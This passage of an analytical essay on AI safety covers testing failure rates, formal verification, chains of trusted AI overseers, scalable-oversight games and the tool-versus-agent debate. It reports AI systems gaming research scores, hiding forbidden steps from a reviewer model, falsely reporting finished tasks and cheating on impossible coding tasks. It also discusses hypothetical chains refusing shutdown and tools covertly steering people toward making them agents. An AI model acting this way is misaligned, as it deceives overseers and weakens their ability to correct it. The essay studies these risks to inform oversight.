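A thousand insulin pumps would reach 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. But the hours have to resemble real use, and a trial on healthy adults in a clinic is weak evidence of how the pump would work for a feverish child at home. The pumps also run the same software, so a single flaw could make all of them fail on the same day. And the record has to be perfect, because one failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

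People can easily conclude too much from a good safety record. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a million safe miles justify only about 63% confidence in that conclusion, and reaching 95% would take three million. They add that the record might stop being valid if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

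*GridAnchor* (2026) shows how much the upper bound on a failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. It describes a set of specialised AI agents for running a power network, with safeguards to catch their errors. The researchers injected about 126 faults over 16 test days. The guarded system carried out no faulty actions, while an unguarded version carried out about 38 per run. If each fault is a trial, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 2.4% per fault. But faults on the same day may not be independent. If each day is a trial, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% per day, or about one day in six, so a grid operator would need a much longer test.

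Nobody can test a new airliner for three billion hours. Even the world's nuclear plants have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, with several meltdowns, so experience alone couldn't show that a new design meets the benchmark. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often the parts fail. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if 1% of one sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, they will fail together about once in 100,000 uses. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another that learned from similar data.

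Better theory can also reduce failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### Proving that a system is safe

Tests cover only a sample of what a system might do, and an attacker can look for what the testers missed. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. By contrast, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

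Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For the insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values to allow for differences between patients. The specification would define an acceptable outcome, such as a less than one in 1,000 chance per year that the pump causes dangerously low blood sugar. The verifier would check whether the pump's software meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, and produce a certificate that other people can check. Ideally the certificate would be a proof, but it could also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

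People would need to understand the world model and the specification but not how the pump's software works, which makes the approach attractive for specialists that developers make from general models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for both. The weaker world models include simulators that nobody can inspect, and the stronger ones include causal models that human experts have fully audited. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete formal description of everything people might want.

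A narrow task makes a system's safety easier to prove as well as to test. Engineers already write formal specifications for limited tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting things. But to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would have to define harm and predict what each user would do with the advice.

### Does a proof cover the real world?

A proof about the pump applies to the equations, and it applies to the patient only if the equations are right. For example, alcohol can lower blood sugar for hours. If the equations leave out this effect, a patient who has been drinking could collapse even though the proof contains no mistake.

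Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very difficult to measure conditions in the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

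Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, and the pump's software provably meets the specification in the model, then the software meets it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a step every five minutes and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 97% for a day, but only 42% for 30 days. A 99.9% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 100 million.

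These are worst cases, because an error in the model may do no harm. But someone still has to show that ε is that small. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience takes about 300 million steps without an error in the model, which ten thousand patients could supply in under four months. A proof can therefore make testing more practical, because people can look for errors in the model instead of waiting for a disaster. They still have to test under realistic conditions and notice any errors.

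The paper also argues that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because people might not be able to read the model inside such a system, and because a plan has to work only once, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. A better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but it provides only a list of conditions under which a system is safe, which is much weaker than an unconditional guarantee.

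Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and checking the system against all of them. But no moving car can pass this check if the set includes someone stepping in front of the car at the last moment, and leaving that out means the check doesn't cover something people will eventually do.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work AI could do if the answer was to use it only for tasks that people can verify. That amount matters a lot for any plan to build only tools with guarantees.

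### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

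The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than expected, which made a team developing specialised AI for the programme seem much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA now expects general models to help write the proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

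So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, several completed and others under way, that should lead to a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the chains. Galois is developing a benchmark for how well AI can reason formally about code. Eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. None of these projects has yet put an AI system with a stated failure probability to work in a hospital or a power grid. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

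Software is a sensible place to concentrate, because people designed it and know its rules. The main obstacle has been the labour that verification takes. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann notes that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. With AI, verification is coming to need much less human work. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ready-made models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

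A team also used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. But a program that left every file unchanged would meet the same specification without compressing anything. As AI takes over finding proofs, people will spend more of their effort deciding what to prove.

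### Letting a general model write the tool

If general models can write programs and help prove them correct, people could deploy the programs and keep the models out of critical systems. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) calls this "mediated control". For example, a city might ask a general model for a better way to manage its reservoirs. The model would write an ordinary program that opens and closes the gates according to fixed rules, and would explain each part of the program. Engineers would test the parts separately and together, including with faults and hostile inputs, and prove the most critical parts correct. Officials would then decide whether to use the program. Once the program was running, the general model would have no control over the reservoirs.

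This would help with reliability, confinement and accountability. The program follows the same rules every time, it can do only what its code allows, and identifiable people approved it. It also doesn't inherit the general model's other abilities, which a pruned or fine-tuned specialist might retain. But the model could put a flaw in the code, by accident or on purpose. A proof would catch the flaw only if the specification ruled out its effects. Reviewers who handed the review to another AI system would have to trust that system too.

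Fixed rules don't always make a program predictable, either. Rivelli gives the example of cellular automata, simple programs in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. Some produce patterns that nobody can predict without running the program. Rivelli recommends choosing programs that people can prove don't behave this way, and closely monitoring any program for which no such proof is possible.

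Some tasks may be impossible to do with a compact program. Nobody knows a short set of rules for finding tumours in scans or predicting how proteins fold, so developers train neural networks to do it. A general model might be able to write a program with millions of lines instead, but Rivelli concedes that it might be too intricate for people to understand. Developers might then have to go back to neural networks.

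Other tasks have no agreed specification. For example, people disagree about which patients should get surgery first, and no proof can settle that, even if the program that decides is short and easy to read. Rivelli accepts that mediated control may not work for problems as complex as climate change or the global economy.

A small verified program can still limit a neural network that nobody can verify. In the insulin pump, a network could suggest doses while a few lines of proven code blocked any dose above a limit set by a doctor, whatever the network did. The network could still give too little insulin, or a permitted dose that was too high for a patient who had skipped a meal. Ammann's plan includes a more elaborate version, in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller can take over.

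### Interpretability and safety cases

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model, which can give people reason to believe or doubt that good test results will continue in new conditions. Researchers might find, for instance, that a program for reading chest scans has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of the disease. Its excellent record at that hospital would then be little evidence that it would work elsewhere.

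In simple cases, researchers can recover the whole method that a network has learned. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network's method into Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code worked for all numbers, including those the network never saw in training. The speaker calls this a toy example. Relins and Birks consider interpretability for large general models an experimental research programme that is too immature to assure safety. An organisation that uses a company's model over the internet usually can't look inside it.

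A safety case combines the available evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. After an accident, investigators can see which claim was wrong and who made it. Ammann adds that the buyer of a system needs a reason to believe that a proof applies to that system. A hospital, for example, would need to know that its pumps run the software version that the developer verified.

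### Testing the standard on driverless cars

Waymo publishes crash data, so its cars are a good test of Aguirre's standard. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's researchers found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. There is good reason to believe this figure, though its exact value is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and Waymo analysed its own product.

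The evidence is weaker for deaths alone. People in the United States have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. Even if Waymo's software had caused no deaths in the 200 million miles its cars have driven, the 3/n rule would only put its rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars did better than the national average, or almost 400 million with one death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, its cars have driven for about 10 million hours, one three-hundredth of the time needed to show by testing that they meet the airliner standard.

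Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. That was a fatal crash involving a Waymo car, but the software didn't cause the death. Waymo also updates its software and expands to new cities, so anyone making a safety case would have to explain why miles driven by older versions in other places are still relevant.

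Waymo's cars do better on confinement. Part of the central model draws on Gemini, so the car would count as a general system under Relins and Birks's rule. But the model in the car controls only the driving, so someone who took it over could cause a crash but couldn't use it to write a computer virus. To judge whether a system is confined, regulators should therefore look at what its outputs can do as well as what kind of model produces them.

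## Can a trusted system vouch for a more capable one?

People can test an insulin pump or a driverless car because they can tell when it has failed, but they might not be able to tell whether a system that designs medicines better than any chemist is working as they intended. Those who see limited systems as steps towards stronger ones hope that each trusted system can check one that is somewhat more capable.

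Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a chain in a paper he drafted in 2007. Armstrong (2008) wrote in *Chaining God*, the message announcing the paper, that he wanted humans to be able to guide an AI far beyond anything they could imagine. People would build a system only a little smarter than themselves, which they could still understand and come to trust. That system would check a slightly smarter one, and so on up the chain. According to Alex_Altair's early version of *AGI Chaining*, an online summary of the idea, each system would stay at its own level after producing its successor so that those below could still communicate with it. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said this reduced the hard problem of making AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

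People would still choose the goals. The top system would predict the consequences of a set of moral rules, and people would decide whether they could accept those consequences. Armstrong thinks people are hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. He calls the procedure political, because the outcome depends on human decisions along the way, and imperfect, because it aims for a very good future instead of the best one.

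A fuller version of the summary, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists the drawbacks Armstrong expected. Each system could improve on the last only as far as its creator could understand, and checks at every level would take time. After a failure, people would have to start again with a system simple enough for them to understand. Armstrong also doubted that the result would come close to the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. The early version adds that the top system might need consent from the bottom of the chain before it could act.

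The fuller summary also covers what people should do if the chain breaks.

| What happens | What people should do |
|---|---|
| Any system reports a breach of trust, or another system reports one about it | Collect diagnostic information and start again |
| The chain passes its checks but behaves in an untrustworthy way | Start again |
| The chain refuses to shut down and can prevent people from forcing it to | Negotiate and hope for the best |
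| The chain keeps failing, or reports that the checks slow progress too much | Accept the limit, or accept an AI they can't trust |
| The chain breaks without anyone noticing | Nothing; "we're probably doomed" |

Armstrong calls the procedure robust, which is fair for failures that people notice while they can still switch the systems off. But if a check wrongly approves a system, the reports that reach people look the same as if the check had worked. Every approval further up then depends on a system that nobody should have trusted.

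### How errors multiply

Suppose a chain has ten checks, each right 99% of the time. All ten will be right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If each check is right 90% of the time, all ten will be right about 35% of the time. For a 99% chance that all ten are right, each check would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

It would be hard to show that a check is that reliable. Testers could establish a 99.9% success rate for an insulin pump by running about 3,000 trials without a failure. But a developer approves each new generation of AI only once, and nobody can approve thousands of dangerous systems to count the mistakes.

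Multiplying the figures also assumes that the checks fail independently, or that each figure was estimated on the condition that the earlier checks succeeded. Neither is likely if people estimate the figures separately and every check uses similar methods. The result can be too low or too high. If a single flaw explained every failure, ten checks at 90% would all succeed 90% of the time, not the 35% that multiplication gives. The result would be too high if the estimates all missed the same problem. Suppose every link relies on the same honesty test, and there is a 5% chance that capable systems can recognise the test and pass it whatever their goals. If the chain fails in that case, ten links at 99% succeed about 86% of the time, and making the individual checks more reliable could not raise this above 95%. Adding more checkers would help little if they were copies of one model or had similar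 training, because they would probably share many blind spots.

### A model of nested oversight

Four MIT researchers, including Tegmark, tried to measure how well such a chain might work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Each language model plays both roles against the others and receives a score for each role. The scores use the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's score is E_G and the overseen system's score is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

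1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time.

These scores measure skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with a separate score, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, except among models too weak to play and models so strong that more ability no longer improves their play. A slope of 1 means that a model with 100 more points of general ability scores 100 points higher in the game.

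In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next overseer. The researchers divide the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into equal steps, then multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

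The result is simple when both slopes are 1. Let g be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and d the gap between their scores in the game. With n steps, the overseen system leads by d − g + g/n points each time. The whole chain therefore succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))^(−n).

The table gives the results for a general gap of 400 points.

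| Number of steps | d = 400 | d = 0 | d = −400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 94% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 31% | 88% |

When d is 0, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. However small the steps are, each succeeds at most 91% of the time, so a very long chain will almost certainly fail. Armstrong's cautious approach of making only small improvements can therefore lower the overall chance of success if it uses too many steps.

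When d is 400, extra steps only hurt. The difference between g and d is the lead an overseer would have over a system of the same general ability, and here it is zero. A chain helps only if that lead is positive, meaning that catching a deception must be easier than getting away with one. Mathematical proof is an extreme example, because a simple program can check a proof written by a far more capable system. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a system has no hidden goals.

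Engels and colleagues then estimated success rates from real games, choosing the best number of steps for each. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of their companions is secretly eliminating them. The villagers act as overseers, and at a general gap of 400 points their estimated success rate was 13.5%. In debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge has to pick the right one. The estimated rate was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates for two other games were near 10%. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

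The trends in the scores were somewhat more encouraging. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge, and in Mafia the ability to detect deception improved faster than the ability to deceive. If this continued, overseers would have a growing advantage over equally capable systems as both improved.

These figures do not give the odds that a real chain would work. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The researchers told models to deceive instead of training them to, and they tested each step separately, although success at one step might depend on what happened at another. The overseers also judged mainly from what other players wrote, whereas a developer could look inside a suspect model or restrict what it can do.

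People might also have to build such chains repeatedly. If they did so once a year, with a 10% chance each time of losing control permanently, the chance of having lost control would reach 50% after about six and a half years. With a 1% chance each time, it would reach 50% after about 69 years.

### Weaker overseers at work

People have to judge the first system in a chain themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They answered about 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% with the model's help, while the model alone got 75%.

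Participants would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every answer, but then they would have missed every error. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong, although it did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

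Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had seemed more promising. They found that people had probably helped partly because they knew facts the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The participants in the new studies were not experts, and professional auditors might have done better. But even experts would be in a similar position if they were judging a system that knew much more than they did.

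Weaker AI models can be useful overseers when someone can count their mistakes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* by Overman and Bayati (2026), a stronger model wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The quickest fix never had a planted flaw, so it served as the safe option. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each fix after seeing it and four random files from the project.

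A program then chose the fix with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ set the level of caution. U measured how much work the stronger model had put into the fix, and Δ measured how far the overseers' scores for it differed from their scores for the safe option. After each choice, the program was told whether the fix contained a planted flaw and changed λ to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ was 1 for a flawed fix and 0 otherwise, α was the target rate of flaws, and η controlled how quickly λ changed. Caution therefore rose sharply after a flawed fix and fell slowly after a sound one.

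With a target of 5%, the program chose flawed fixes 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% without oversight. But it solved only 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the safe option solved 12.0%, and always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0%, so oversight lost most of the benefit of the stronger model's best work.

Overman and Bayati prove that their method keeps the long-run rate of harm near the target. The proof requires that someone observe the harm and that there be a safe option to fall back on. In a chain, people could fall back on keeping the current system, but they might not learn that they had approved a dangerous successor until it was too late to become more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

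### Can AI do the research?

A chain also needs methods for making each new system trustworthy. Many researchers hope AI will help find these methods, and Plan A's long pause is meant to give AI systems time to do so.

One problem they could work on, weak-to-strong supervision, closely resembles the chain itself. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train systems that surpass them. Ideally the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80%, a strong model that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

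In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The copies proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared the results. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

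The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another method worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it brought no significant improvement. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough.

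The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the weak teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics question, because that answer was usually right. Another was supposed to predict whether code was correct but ran the code to find out. The researchers disqualified these attempts. The copies also soon settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point, which is a reason to doubt that copies of one model would catch one another's errors.

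*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up study, tested agents on a wider range of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

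For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours of work on average. But the agents could learn from failed attempts, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

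Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a link in a chain, having Claude Sonnet 5 develop further training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After this training, which used only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the ten faults. They caution that this result does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment.

The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid forbidden steps from the model that reviewed their code. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

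### Research that is hard to check

Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, but much alignment research has no reliable score. When Anthropic announced the August results, it called measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". Weak-to-strong supervision has the same limitation, because researchers need the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap a method recovers, and they would often lack those answers for a system that surpassed people.

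In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what this means for a chain of AI systems. In the plan they describe, people and copies of one system, Agent N, gather evidence that the next system, Agent N+1, is not pursuing a hidden goal. They combine the evidence into a probability. If it is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The researchers argue that this process could lead the developer to confidently approve a dangerous system even if no agent tried to sabotage the process.

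Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. They also have to combine results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Even a hundred accurate studies could produce a badly wrong probability if researchers treated them as independent when combining them.

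Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. Later agents may produce more studies than people can compare, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

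Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. People can catch these errors because they know the tasks are impossible, but they would not already know whether a new theory of how to align superintelligence was correct.

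Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. They could correct this mistake because it didn't stop anyone from running more experiments, whereas deploying a misaligned superintelligence might.

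Researchers have two main ideas for improving AI's work on such tasks. The first is to train agents on research that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to research they can't check. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods might help, though the failure to improve Sonnet 4 shows that success in a small experiment may not carry over. The second is to divide hard tasks into parts that people can check, or have AI systems debate the answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind are enough, because someone still has to combine the pieces of evidence and work out which errors they share.

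A more cautious arrangement would give agents only work that people can score, and leave the final judgement to people. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. People could then benefit from AI research without having to trust an agent's opinion that its successor is safe. But safety research could advance only as fast as people could judge it, and most of the billion fast AI researchers that Kokotajlo imagines would be waiting for a human decision.

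## Would tools turn into agents?

Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether powerful AI could stay a tool. Agents have made progress on alignment research partly because they can run experiments and learn from the results. A system that only answers questions can't do that by itself, so even people who worry about agents have reasons to use agents.

### Google Maps as a model for AGI

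In 2012 Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces this part of his critique. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't trying to make the driver do anything, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

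In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and some alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose which to build. Karnofsky thought they could separate the two in almost all existing software, and probably in AGI too. An AGI in "tool mode" could help people work out how to make agents safe.

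In reply to objections, he said that a tool that needed more data could list what to collect and why, and people would collect it. If people used the tool to improve itself, they could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Someone might still build an agent to gain power, but he thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory anyway and would have to be stopped with security measures.

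Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* accepted that a tool AI might be the best option, but argued that summarising for a person is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, which no person could check. If a tool output a DNA sequence that was supposed to produce a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check that either. Developers might therefore tell the system to give answers that people understand and accept. The system would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user, which is a way of acting on the world.

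In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an AI system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system looks for an accurate answer with a low cost, and it replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction is accurate and the treatment costs nothing. A system that optimized for good results instead of accuracy might give people false answers that led them to take the actions it rated best.

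He also doubted that software naturally leaves decisions to people. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected, and people can still use general models that way. But chatbots also tend to flatter people, which is a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky described. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes this tendency to the way developers train chatbots to please their users.

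### Are agents worth more than tools?

Even if developers can build a safe tool, they may want to turn it into an agent. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are more useful because they don't wait for people, and become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

A person who approves each decision at a trading firm soon becomes the slowest step, as trials are in drug development, and this limits the benefit of better software. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including by clicking on the wrong square.

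This argument is convincing for trading and chess, but it depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If a city needs three months to approve a new power grid, it loses little when an engineer spends another day checking the design. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

The argument about intelligence is that a system can learn and think more efficiently if it chooses its own actions. Suppose a chemist knows that a material melts at one of 1,024 possible temperatures, and each test shows only whether the material has melted. If the chemist has to choose all the tests in advance, they need 1,023 to be certain of the answer. If they can choose each test after seeing the last result, they need only ten, because each one can rule out half the remaining temperatures. Gwern describes similar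 gains when AI systems choose which examples to learn from, how long to think and which parts of an input to concentrate on. He adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

But the chemist doesn't need an agent to get this benefit. A few lines of code could pick the next temperature, and a person could run the test. Many of Gwern's examples are choices that a network makes internally. AlphaFold makes some of these too, using attention to concentrate on the most relevant parts of the input, yet it does nothing between queries. So the benefits of internal choices don't show that a system needs freedom to act in the world.

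Gwern makes the better point that drivers follow Google Maps' directions, which changes the traffic it predicts and can make driving in an area worse for everyone. A tool with many users can have large effects without taking any action itself.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in reply to Gwern that AI systems get most of their capability from learning to predict static data. In his account, 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early model for ChatGPT, went into predicting the next piece of text. A light "adapter" then turned the result into a useful chatbot. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, but he thinks that agents and tools will specialise, with large predictors supplying most of the intelligence.

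His figure describes a model from 2022, and developers now rely more on training models by having them attempt tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from such attempts, in simulations and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of other good training data. If so, models will get more of their intelligence from acting than GPT-3.5 did.

Barak's argument also poses a problem for people who want to stop at tools. If most of a system's capability comes from the predictor, developers can have a very capable system that isn't an agent, but anyone who holds it can turn it into one with little extra work. The light layer that turns a predictor into an agent can also greatly affect safety. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code, GPT-4o recommended hiring a killer.

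### Might a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool's own advice could start turning it into an agent. Suppose a hospital asks a planning tool how to shorten waiting times within its budget. The tool considers everything the hospital could use, including staff, rooms, money and the tool itself, which may be the most capable of these resources. So the best plan might be to let the tool run the appointment system. Armstrong thinks the same would be true of almost any goal, and more so for smarter tools.

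This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated proposal that turned the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that led the hospital to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong adds that some tools might have a motive to hide this part of a plan, depending on the preferences people had programmed into them.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent that kept going. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest a plan that included such an agent and then stop as instructed. Another commenter expected developers to improve tools gradually, starting from versions that had never become agents, and thought it mattered more to define the point at which a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong said he could construct a simple case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, but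 that showing how far this applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

The argument applies only to tools that can propose almost any kind of plan and have enough information about themselves to include themselves in it. A general chatbot meets both conditions. AlphaFold outputs only protein structures, so it can't advise people to give it more power. If a general tool openly recommends that people turn it into an agent, they can refuse. Advice that covertly leads them to do so is more worrying, but it requires a system that already selects its advice based on the results that advice will produce, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised.

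### Do hard problems require goals?

Another argument is that a system can't solve certain problems without behaving like an agent, even if people call it a tool. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success at long, difficult tasks and "wanting" are more or less the same thing. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps pursuing a target despite obstacles. A chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense because it can achieve checkmate against many different defences. A system that switched targets after each setback would rarely finish a long project.

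Soares adds that an AI system's target may not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they developed separate desires for food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. If an AI system has the wrong target and has become very good at getting past obstacles, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle for it to get past.

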